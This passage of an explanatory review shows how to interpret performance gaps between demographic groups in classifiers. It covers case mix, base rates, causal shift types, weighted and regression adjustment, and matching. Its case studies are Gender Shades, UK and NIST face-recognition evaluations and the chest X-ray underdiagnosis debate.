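| Average prediction with group membership | 1 | 4 |
| Squared error with group membership | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Using group membership lowers the error for both groups, but two students with equal knowledge now get predictions 1.8 points apart if they belong to different groups. A gap in squared error also remains. If knowledge and exam error are normally distributed, the best predictor for each group has a squared error of 1/3 for the larger group and 1/2 for the smaller. The same exam error creates more irreducible noise in the smaller group because its members differ more in what they know.

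Khani and Liang then added equal noise to all the inputs, except group membership, in three real datasets. The gap in squared error grew for crime rates in US communities grouped by race, and for law students' grades by race when the model was not given group membership. It did not grow for law students or secondary-school students grouped by sex, where the groups are similar in size and variance. These results agree with the theory, but the experiments cover only linear models that predict numbers.

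### Measuring difficulty before training

Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, compare the difficulty of two groups' data before anyone builds a classifier for use. They compute 14 measures of complexity for each group, such as the share of cases near the boundary between classes and the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They look for rules linking a difference above 0.1 between the groups in one of these measures to unfair results from three standard learning methods. Their fairness measures compare positive rates, true positive rates and precision, so the results are only indirect evidence about gaps in accuracy.

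The links were clearest in 73 synthetic datasets. Logistic regression had unequal true positive rates in 38% of these datasets, but in 10 of the 11 where the groups differed in the share of cases near the boundary. The link was much weaker in 30 real datasets, where true positive rates were unequal in 6 of the 9 with this difference and in half overall. Groups that differed in class imbalance often had unequal rates of positive predictions too, but that is nearly automatic, because a model usually predicts fewer positives for a group with fewer positive labels.

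The measures also miss some kinds of bias. When Suárez Ferreira and colleagues left a relevant variable out of the synthetic data, or distorted how it was measured, the groups hardly differed in complexity. A difference in complexity can prompt a closer look at a group's data, but they caution that it doesn't explain why that group is harder to classify.

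## Differences in case mix and how to adjust for them

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups on each kind of case and still be less accurate overall for one of them, because that group has more of the hard cases. Analysts can adjust the performance gap for this difference in case mix in several ways. These methods give the same result when the classifier does equally well for both groups within each kind of case, but they can give quite different results when it does not.

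### Gaps from case mix and base rates

Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whichever group they come from. Easy cases make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The accuracies are

$$A: \ 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 90\%, \qquad B: \ 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 80\%.$$

The 10-point gap comes entirely from case mix. Case mix can also hide a difference. If B had the easier mix instead, and the classifier were 10 points less accurate for B on both kinds of case, it would be 80% accurate for both groups.

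Base rates can have the same effect. Take a classifier that catches 90% of positives and clears 70% of negatives in both groups. At a base rate of $\pi$ its accuracy is

$$0.9\pi + 0.7(1-\pi) = 0.7 + 0.2\pi,$$

which is 80% for a group with a base rate of 50% and 72% for a group with a base rate of 10%. Precision differs even more, at 75% and 25%. The direction of the accuracy gap depends on which label the classifier handles better. If it caught 70% of positives and cleared 90% of negatives, the group with the lower base rate would have the higher accuracy, 88% against 80%.

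This arithmetic is worth doing on real data before attributing a gap to base rates. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* evaluates a neural network that predicts which emergency patients will make an unplanned return visit within 72 hours. Among patients aged 18 to 40, 6.5% returned and the accuracy was 83.9%. Among those over 65, 27.4% returned and the accuracy was 66.4%. The true positive rate was about 80% to 83% in every subgroup. If the two age groups had differed only in base rate, accuracy for the older patients would have been about 83.7%, so the base rate explains almost none of the gap. Based on these figures, the network correctly predicted no return for about 84% of the younger patients who did not return, but only about 61% of the older ones.

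*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. Across subgroups that an algorithm found in the data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and the base rate from 8% to 61%. Unequal base rates alone would not have changed the true positive or true negative rate, but the true positive rate differed significantly in 7 of the 15 subgroups and the true negative rate in 10.

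### Four ways for groups to differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal graphs to work out when to expect a gap and what could explain it. Each graph connects a case's inputs, its label and its group. Depending on the task, the inputs may help cause the label, as smoking helps cause a later heart attack, or the label may cause the inputs, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. The graphs link group membership to either the inputs or the label through unrecorded factors that differ between groups, such as living conditions, rather than treating membership itself as a cause. The two causal directions and two possible links give four simple cases.

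| | Graph in words | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs cause the label; unrecorded factors link group and inputs | How common each kind of input is | The chance of a positive label, given the inputs |
| Outcome shift | Inputs cause the label; unrecorded factors link group and label | The chance of a positive label, given the inputs | How common each kind of input is |
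| Label shift | The label causes the inputs; unrecorded factors link group and label | The base rate | What positive and negative cases look like |
| Presentation shift | The label causes the inputs; unrecorded factors link group and inputs | What positive or negative cases look like | The base rate |

For example, if one group has more smokers but smoking is equally dangerous in both, that is covariate shift. If equally heavy smokers have more heart attacks in one group, perhaps because they get worse medical care, that is outcome shift. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray in both, that is label shift. If the disease is equally common in both but looks different, that is presentation shift. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

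Pfohl and colleagues then ask which variable explains a gap. Let $R$ be the classifier's score, $Y$ the label and $A$ the group. A control variable $V$ explains the gap if

$$\{R, Y\} \perp A \mid V,$$

which means that among cases with the same value of $V$, scores and labels occur together in the same proportions in every group. Giving the groups the same distribution of $V$ then removes the gap. The candidates are the inputs, the label and the score.

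| | Classifier that does not use the group | Best possible classifier that uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs (also the score, if the classifier is the best possible) | Inputs or score |
| Label shift | Label | Score |
| Outcome or presentation shift, or a combination | None of the three | Score |

Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to, and a classifier that does not use the group gives them the same score. Under label shift, positive cases in the two groups have similar inputs and so receive similar scores, as do negative cases. Both arguments hold whether the classifier is good or bad. They fail under outcome shift, because people in different groups with the same inputs and the same score have different chances of a positive label.

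The score can account for the gap in every row of the last column because the best possible classifier with group membership as an input gives correct probabilities for each group. A score of 0.3 therefore means a 30% chance of a positive label for everyone who receives it.

### Why the best classifier can still have a gap

None of the four graphs guarantees equal performance, even for the best possible classifier, because noise can still differ between the groups. In the example of easy and hard cases, suppose 5% of easy cases and 70% of hard cases have a positive label, and the inputs reveal only whether a case is easy or hard. The best possible classifier then answers "negative" for every easy case and "positive" for every hard one. It is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, so its accuracy is again 90% for group A and 80% for group B, and the whole gap is due to irreducible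 noise.

This is covariate shift, so adjusting for the label would not remove the differences in error rates between the groups. The classifier flags 78% of the positives in A and 95% in B, and it wrongly flags 7% of the negatives in A and 32% in B. Someone who compared only the false positive rates might conclude that the classifier was unfair to B, although it applies the same correct probabilities to everyone.

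Under label shift, using group membership improves predictions but makes the error rates unequal. The earlier classifier catches 90% of positives and clears 70% of negatives. In the group with a base rate of 10%, only a quarter of the people it flags are positive. If its yes-or-no answer and group membership were the only information available, the most accurate new classifier would therefore call everyone in that group negative. Accuracy there would rise from 72% to 90%, but the new classifier would catch none of that group's positives, while still catching 90% of positives in the other group.

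Base rates within each group can also change between years or places, while the group's positive and negative cases keep looking the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) formally defines this change, which can differ between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) simulated it by moving the groups' base rates apart after training. For models whose internal features did not depend on the group once the label was known, the gap in error rates stayed flat, but the groups' rates of positive predictions diverged. An accuracy gap can likewise appear at a new hospital even if the classifier handles positives and negatives there as before.

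### When selection distorts the data

The analysis so far assumes that the data represent the population. Pfohl and colleagues also add a variable to each graph for whether a case enters the dataset, and ask whether the best possible classifier for the selected cases still works for the whole population. For a classifier that uses group membership as an input, the answer depends on what determines which cases are selected.

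- If selection depends only on the inputs, the group or both, the classifier's probabilities are still correct in the full population.
- If it depends only on the label, the probabilities are wrong, but a given score still means the same chance of a positive label in every group.
- If it depends on the label together with the inputs or the group, a given score can mean different things for different groups.

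One of their simulations shows how serious the last problem can be. Negative cases enter the dataset 80% of the time in both groups, but positive cases enter 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the share of positives in the selected data is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.8} \approx 38\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.8} \approx 24\%.$$

A classifier that fits the selected data perfectly will learn these two figures, and a test set collected in the same way will seem to confirm them. Neither comparing the groups nor adjusting for the inputs, the label or the score will reveal the error unless the analyst knows something about how the cases were selected.

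Equal true and false positive rates in the selected data may also fail to carry over to the full population. The graphs guarantee equal rates there only under label shift, and only if neither the selection nor the classifier depends on the group.

### Weighted evaluation

If the data are representative, Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting each group's performance both with and without adjustment for case mix. The procedure for a group $a$ is as follows.

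1. Choose a control variable $V$ using knowledge of how the data arose. (Whether to adjust for something like image quality is a harder question, because the people who make the images can often improve it.)
2. Train a second model to estimate, from $V$ alone, the probability that a case belongs to group $a$.
3. Give every case in the test set, from all groups, this probability as its weight $w_i$.
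4. Compute the weighted average of the performance measure $m_i$ over all cases. This is how the classifier would perform on the whole population if the population had group $a$'s distribution of $V$.
5. Subtract this average from the group's own performance.
6. Resample the test cases many times (10,000 in their experiments) to get a confidence interval for the difference.

In symbols,

$$w_i = P(A = a \mid V_i), \qquad M_a = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad T_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a} m_i - M_a,$$

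where $n_a$ is the number of test cases in the group. If $V$ explains the gap, $T_a$ should be zero apart from chance.

In the original example, the classifier is 95% accurate on easy cases and 70% accurate on hard ones. A test set with 1,000 cases from each group has 1,200 easy cases, a third of them from B, and 800 hard cases, three-quarters of them from B. Weighting each easy case by 1/3 and each hard case by 3/4 gives the equivalent of 400 easy and 600 hard cases, which is B's case mix. Accuracy on the weighted test set is $M_B = 80\%$, the same as B's own accuracy, so $T_B = 0$. Without weights, the population's accuracy is 85% and B appears to be 5 points behind.

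Now suppose the classifier is only 60% accurate on B's hard cases and everything else stays the same. Accuracy for B falls to 74%, but $T_B$ is only −1.5 points, despite the 10-point difference on hard cases. The population includes B, which supplies most of the hard cases, so B's own poor results pull the comparison figure down to 75.5%. $T_a$ is a sensible test of whether a difference remains after adjustment, but a poor measure of the size of the difference between two groups.

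Analysts can avoid this by comparing B directly with A, weighting A's cases by $P(B \mid V)/P(A \mid V)$ so that they match B's mix. A's accuracy is then 80%, 6 points higher than B's. Pfohl and colleagues point out that these weights can become extremely large where A has few cases like B's, which makes the estimate unstable. Their own weights always lie between 0 and 1.

### Simulations and census data

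Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for each graph, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, with and without the group as an input. In the label shift simulation, the groups had base rates of 50% and 10%. The results generally matched the theory. For classifiers that did not use the group, adjusting for the inputs removed the differences under covariate shift, and adjusting for the label removed them under label shift. Adding the group as an input improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift and one special case.

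In that special case, the inputs almost completely revealed which group a person belonged to, so adjusting for them seemed to explain any gap, whatever its cause. If the second model can identify every member of group B, the formula gives B's cases a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The method then compares B with itself, and $T_B$ is zero by construction. This could easily happen with chest X-rays, because networks can recognise a patient's race from the image. A $T_B$ of zero after adjusting for the whole image would therefore be little evidence for or against bias.

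They also applied the method to two prediction tasks that use California census records, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. The first is to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, which is true of 20% of the Hispanic group and 50% of the White group. The second is to predict whether a person with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. The share who have it ranges from 29% in the Asian group to 51% in the Black group.

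Adding the group as an input improved income predictions only slightly, and differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps. For health insurance, adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded characteristics seem to have different chances of being insured depending on their group. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the results cannot show why.

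In the income task, scores from the model without group information did not mean the same thing for a small group labelled "Other" (8,910 of about 950,000 people) as for the rest. Adding the group as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because it had so few members.

### Regression adjustment

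Regression is a more familiar way to adjust for case mix. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used it in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* to evaluate their own company's product. The product reads medical records and recommends that a health insurer either approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. They counted an error whenever the recommendation differed from a nurse's decision. The 7,166 cases fell under 27 medical guidelines. Some guidelines produced more errors than others, and the mix of guidelines differed between groups.

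They fitted a logistic regression for the probability of an error:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{error}) = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \gamma_{\text{guideline}} + \text{terms for other characteristics}.$$

Here $\beta_A$ is the effect of the group and $\gamma$ has a separate value for each guideline. We use the fitted model to predict the average error rate over all the cases twice, first as if everyone belonged to one group and then as if everyone belonged to the other. The adjusted gap is the difference between the two averages. In the original example of easy and hard cases, with groups of equal size, both averages would be 15%.

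The gap in error rates was at most 0.6 percentage points for sex, age, race and a proxy for income, both before and after adjustment. But only 920 cases had a recorded race, and the confidence intervals for the adjusted racial gap extended past the 5-point margin the company had set. Selvaraj and colleagues call the result for race inconclusive.

Regression can use sparse data efficiently because it pools information across guidelines. However, using a single $\beta_A$ adds the assumption that group membership multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor under every guideline. A product that was worse for women under one guideline and better for them under another could have an adjusted gap of zero.

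### Matching similar people

Analysts can compare only people who have a close match in the other group, instead of weighting everyone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterpart Fairness*, do this in two steps. They first estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to a given group, and shortlist people from the other group with similar scores. People with different characteristics can have the same score, so the second step is to choose the closest match on the shortlist using a distance measure learned from the data.

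Matching widened the gap between Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data on reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 62.9% | 70.1% | 7.2 points |
| Accuracy, matched pairs | 67.0% | 87.6% | 20.6 points |
| Accuracy, unmatched people | 62.4% | 67.2% | 4.8 points |

The gap in true positive rates also grew, from 16 to 44 points. Among patients with sepsis, for whom the task was to predict ventilator use, it grew from 10 to 27 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that including the rest of the population can dilute signs of bias against comparable people.

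The COMPAS result needs some caution. The accuracy figures imply that only about one defendant in eight had a match, so the wide gap describes a small and unusual part of the data. It is also hard to explain why the average predicted risk differed by 44 points between the matched groups, compared with 28 points in the full dataset. If the pairs had near-identical inputs, a classifier that used only those inputs would normally give them similar scores. Either the classifier used race itself or the pairs still differed in ways that affected its predictions. Wang and colleagues checked the matches by comparing the two groups' average characteristics, which can agree even when the people in each pair are quite different.

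Matching also requires the groups' propensity scores to overlap. Wang and colleagues dropped two other datasets, one on German bank credit and one on US incomes, because the scores did not overlap at all. With matching, this problem is at least visible, whereas weighted evaluation of the same data could give a $T_a$ of zero.

### Attributing a gap to particular shifts

Adjustment asks how much of a gap remains after accounting for case mix. Another approach divides the whole gap among its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for performance drops between two datasets, and Pfohl and colleagues applied its weighting to groups. The central idea is to compare performance only on inputs that are reasonably common on both sides. If $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ are how common inputs $x$ are in each group, the shared distribution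 $S$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x)+p_B(x)}.$$

To estimate it, one trains a model to tell the two groups apart and gives more weight to cases that it finds hard to place. Let $L_A(x)$ and $L_B(x)$ be the average loss for inputs $x$ in each group. The gap in loss is then the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{E_S[L_A] - E_A[L_A]}_{\text{from A's mix to the shared mix}} + \underbrace{E_S[L_B - L_A]}_{\text{same inputs, different loss}} + \underbrace{E_B[L_B] - E_S[L_B]}_{\text{from the shared mix to B's mix}}.$$

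In the altered example, where accuracy on B's hard cases is 60%, the error rates are 10% for A and 26% for B. Hard cases make up 36% of the shared distribution, and the three terms are 4.0, 3.6 and 8.4 points. Case mix accounts for 12.4 points of the 16-point gap, and different performance on the same kind of case accounts for the other 3.6. But this split depends on the choice of $S$, and the other methods give different splits for the same classifier.

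| Comparison | Share of hard cases | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, both with A's mix | 20% | 2 points |
| A and B, both with the shared mix | 36% | 3.6 points |
| A and B, both with the average mix | 40% | 4 points |
| A and B, both with B's mix | 60% | 6 points |
| B and the whole population, both with B's mix ($T_B$) | 60% | 1.5 points |

Each adjusted gap is correct for the case mix it uses, so a report that gives only one should state that mix. The accuracies on hard cases, 70% for A and 60% for B, are more informative than any adjusted gap. When there are many inputs, there are too many kinds of case to list, so some summary is unavoidable.

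Cai and colleagues use the three terms to choose a remedy. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The middle term was large, which suggested that people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate for the general population. Most of the loss of accuracy came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and retraining on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, giving more weight to the older people already there was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

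When a method divides a gap among more than two causes, the share given to each can depend on the order of the changes. In the altered example, giving group A the mix of group B adds 10 points to its error rate, and then lowering accuracy on hard cases to 60% adds 6. In the opposite order, the lower accuracy adds 2 points and the new mix adds 14. Shapley values, from game theory, average each change's effect over all possible orders, which here gives 12 points to the mix and 4 to the lower accuracy. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies them to models that outline structures in medical images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that an established method of this type requires a known causal graph and labelled data from both settings, which analysts often lack. The method in *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley,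 Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) needs no causal graph, but it explains changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's approval rate, not in its errors.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, also do without a full causal graph. They test whether any sufficiently large subgroup suffers a large drop in performance, and then which variables could account for it. One of their models predicted which patients would have an unplanned return to hospital. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The tests identified the number of past emergency visits as a possible explanation. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they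 corrected the discrepancy, differences in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The apparent difference in case mix was partly a data error, and adjusting for the inputs would have treated that error as a legitimate explanation for the drop.

### Hard cases and missing training data

Pfohl and colleagues warn that adjustment can also mislead when the classifier is poor. Under covariate shift, even a very bad classifier passes the test for the inputs if it does not use the group. The test cannot distinguish cases that are hard for any classifier from cases that this one never learned to handle.

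In the original example, the classifier is 70% accurate on hard cases in both groups. This may be the best any classifier could do, or it may be a result of how the developers chose their data. Suppose the hard cases are patients with an unusual form of a disease, and the developers collected very few of them. With enough examples, accuracy on these patients would be 93%, and the groups' accuracies would be 94.6% and 93.8%. Nearly all of the 10-point gap would then be due to the developers' choice of data, which makes it group bias. Yet $T_B$ is zero in both situations, and regression, matching and the shared distribution would also attribute the whole gap to case mix. An auditor looking for this kind of fault in the training data would therefore miss it by adjusting for the type of case.

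A learning curve for the hard cases is the obvious check, but a flat curve is difficult to interpret. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested adding data from other sources to models for intensive-care patients and found no significant relationship between the number of patients added from a subgroup and the change in that subgroup's AUC. At one hospital, every addition improved the overall AUC but significantly reduced the AUC for Black patients. If hard cases stay hard after one attempt to add data, the cause may therefore still be how the developers trained the classifier.

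## Differences in how data are collected and labelled

A case can be hard to classify because of what is in it or because of how it was recorded. A faint shadow on a lung is difficult to see in any X-ray, and the wrong exposure can make even a clear one difficult to see. People also choose whose images enter a test set, which images to compare and which labels count as correct. Inferring group bias from a generalisation gap assumes that neither recording quality nor these choices favour one group, and research on faces and chest X-rays gives good reason to check that assumption.

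### Gender Shades and its follow-ups

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. The table gives the error rates.

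| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women, compared with 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people. Looking at gender or skin colour alone would have hidden much of this disparity.

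Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether photography could explain the gaps, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin better. The South African portraits had the most consistent lighting and poses, and they included many people with lighter and with darker skin. The pattern held there too, so image quality did not seem to be responsible. A follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), supports this. After the three companies released new versions, the error rates for darker-skinned women on the same portraits fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The portraits had not changed, so they must have contained enough information for a better classifier to get many more of them right. (By then the companies knew about the test and may have tuned their programs to it.)

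Other researchers tested whether skin tone itself causes the errors. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally changed the skin tone in photographs and found little effect on the classification. Their further analysis suggested that the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered, and that make-up strongly predicted a "female" label. In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated artificial faces that differed in only one attribute. Ordinary photographs had suggested that gender and skin colour affected the errors, whereas the artificial faces suggested that gender, hair length, age and facial hair did. If darker-skinned women in a set of photographs have short hair more often than lighter-skinned women, a classifier that relies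 on hair length will do worse for them even if skin tone itself has no effect.

These experiments change the explanation for the gap, but they do not show that the classifiers are unbiased. A classifier that relies on long hair and make-up to recognise women puts some groups of women at a disadvantage, and its developers could have trained it on a wider range of women. Recolouring a finished photograph also cannot reproduce the detail a camera fails to capture when a photograph is underexposed, so the result on skin tone has little bearing on the effect of cameras.

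People can also be assigned to the wrong group. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, cite research showing that the Fitzpatrick scale is a poor predictor of skin tone. Random assignment errors mix the groups and make a gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 10% of the people in each belong in the other, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16.

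### Photographs, pairs and thresholds

A face recognition algorithm, unlike one that classifies gender, compares two photographs and gives the pair a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score passes a threshold. It can match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match).

Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, list the factors that can produce a racial gap in this task. They call four of them data-driven:

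- how the similarity scores are distributed in each group;
- how well the algorithm represents the faces of each group;
- how well the test images represent the people on whom somebody will use the system;
- the conditions in which photographers took the images.

The other two, which they call scenario factors, are the threshold and the choice of which pairs of different people to compare. Whoever runs or tests the system chooses both. The list includes the distribution of scores for completeness. Every gap appears as a difference between the groups' distributions, and Cavazos and colleagues remark that such differences explain "both everything and nothing", because the reason for the differences still needs explaining.

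Studies support several of these causes. In a 2011 study that Cavazos and colleagues review, a combination of Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and a combination of East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The gap therefore cannot be due only to one group's faces being harder to recognise. Cook and colleagues tested 11 commercial systems on 363 volunteers and found that, of the characteristics they examined, skin reflectance affected performance most. The systems took longer to capture a usable image of people with darker skin, and gave lower similarity scores to two images of the same person when that person had darker skin. Krishnapriya and colleagues found that using only photographs that met the international passport standard improved accuracy for both African American and Caucasian faces. Differences in image quality explained only part of the racial gap.

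The choice of pairs can create a gap by itself. Two people of different race or sex usually look less alike than two people of the same race and sex, so an algorithm rarely confuses them. Suppose it wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs from the same group and 1 in 100,000 pairs from different groups, and that group A makes up 95% of the test set and group B 5%. If the tester pairs people at random, the false match rates are

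$$A: \ 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00095, \qquad B: \ 0.05 \times 0.001 + 0.95 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00006.$$

The rate looks 16 times higher for group A, although the algorithm handles the two groups identically. Cavazos and colleagues recommend yoking, their term for comparing people only with others of the same race, sex and age.

Cavazos and colleagues also ran an experiment on image difficulty, testing one older algorithm and three neural networks on photographs of East Asian and Caucasian people from the University of Notre Dame. The photographs were all taken indoors within a single academic year, under the same conditions for both groups. They came in three sets of about 385 people each, called the Good, the Bad and the Ugly according to how well earlier algorithms had performed on them.

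The two newest networks were almost perfect for both groups on the Good images and still had almost no gap on the Bad ones. No algorithm was perfect for either group on the Ugly images, and all three networks were more accurate for Caucasian faces. An auditor with only good photographs would have concluded that the newest networks treated the groups equally. The older algorithm had no such gap on the Ugly images, but this is weak evidence in its favour because it combined the three best performers from a 2006 competition, and those three performers' scores had determined which images counted as Ugly.

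The AUC didn't show the gap either. Over all the images, the newest network's AUC was slightly higher for East Asian faces (0.9999) than for Caucasian ones (0.9997). But real systems use thresholds that allow very few false matches, and at those thresholds the network recognised Caucasian faces more reliably. At any one threshold, all four algorithms also produced more false matches for East Asian faces.

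### Official tests in 2025 and 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, continuously tests face recognition algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin can produce a gap between groups. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another. One possible cause is a shortage of the first group's faces in the training data.

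British tests used the same photographs for two algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the algorithm that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers with the same set of cameras and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from six combinations of ethnicity and sex. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a system without a threshold also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of those are wrong. The next table shows the results at two thresholds.

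| | Correct person found (threshold 0.9) | False match when the person is not in the database (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the system found Asian people most often and Black people least often. At 0.8 it found between 98.7% and 99.4% of each ethnic group, but the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Lowering the threshold therefore replaced a gap in correct matches with a gap in false ones. Black men had the lowest rate of correct matches and Black women the highest rate of false ones, so a single accuracy figure for Black people would have combined two different problems. Poor photography probably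 does not explain the false matches, because image quality was generally good and NIST finds that such differences persist in excellent photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs to test the planned replacement. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and produced no false matches, so there could be no gap between groups. Gaps appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people.

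The large gap in false matches must have come mostly from the older of the two algorithms, because the newer one did not produce it from the same photographs. For missed matches, the ethnic groups ranked in the same order under both algorithms when the threshold was high. The cause could be something in the photographs, such as exposure, or similar weaknesses in both algorithms.

The best algorithms can have no measurable gap on good photographs at a well-chosen threshold, but this is not true of every system in use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police were using version 5.5 of their algorithm when 5.9 was current. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors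 Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Gaps do not always favour white people, however. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that in the laboratory's 2026 test of a system for live video, the rate of correct matches ranged from 94% for Black men to 86% for white men, though the difference was not statistically significant.

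A system with a perfect score on good photographs may still do badly on poor ones, as the experiment with the Ugly images showed. The laboratory's photographers retook pictures that were blurred or showed the volunteer with closed eyes, and set the failures aside. Police searches often start from security camera or phone footage, and the inspectors found that officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The custody photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of those from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

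### The underdiagnosis dispute

In medicine, the central dispute is about labels. In *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of them. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the radiologist's report mentioned no disease. An ill patient whom a network labels "no finding" might wait longer for treatment, so the researchers used the rate of this error to measure underdiagnosis. The rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and higher still for some combinations, such as Hispanic women. They concluded that the networks systematically underdiagnosed under-served patients.

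Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential Sources of Dataset Bias Complicate Investigation of Underdiagnosis by Machine Learning Algorithms* that the study could not separate bias in the networks from bias in the data. They did not claim that the networks were fair. The test images were a random part of the same collections as the training images, so any fault in the labels would affect both. A difference in error rates therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how the labels were wrong and for which groups.

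Label errors can produce this pattern even if they are equally common in both groups, which makes the objection stronger than it may seem. Software extracts the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports. Suppose that it wrongly records a disease for 5% of healthy patients in both groups, and that a classifier is always right about who is ill. Suppose also that half the patients in group A are ill, compared with a tenth in group B.

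| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually ill | 500 | 100 |
| Healthy, but labelled ill | 25 | 45 |
| Total labelled ill | 525 | 145 |
| Apparent underdiagnosis | 25/525 = 4.8% | 45/145 = 31% |

The classifier misses none of the ill patients in group B, but it appears to miss almost a third of them. A difference in base rates does not change the true positive rate when the labels are correct, but it does here because some labels are wrong. Young patients are more often healthy, so they could show this pattern without any underdiagnosis.

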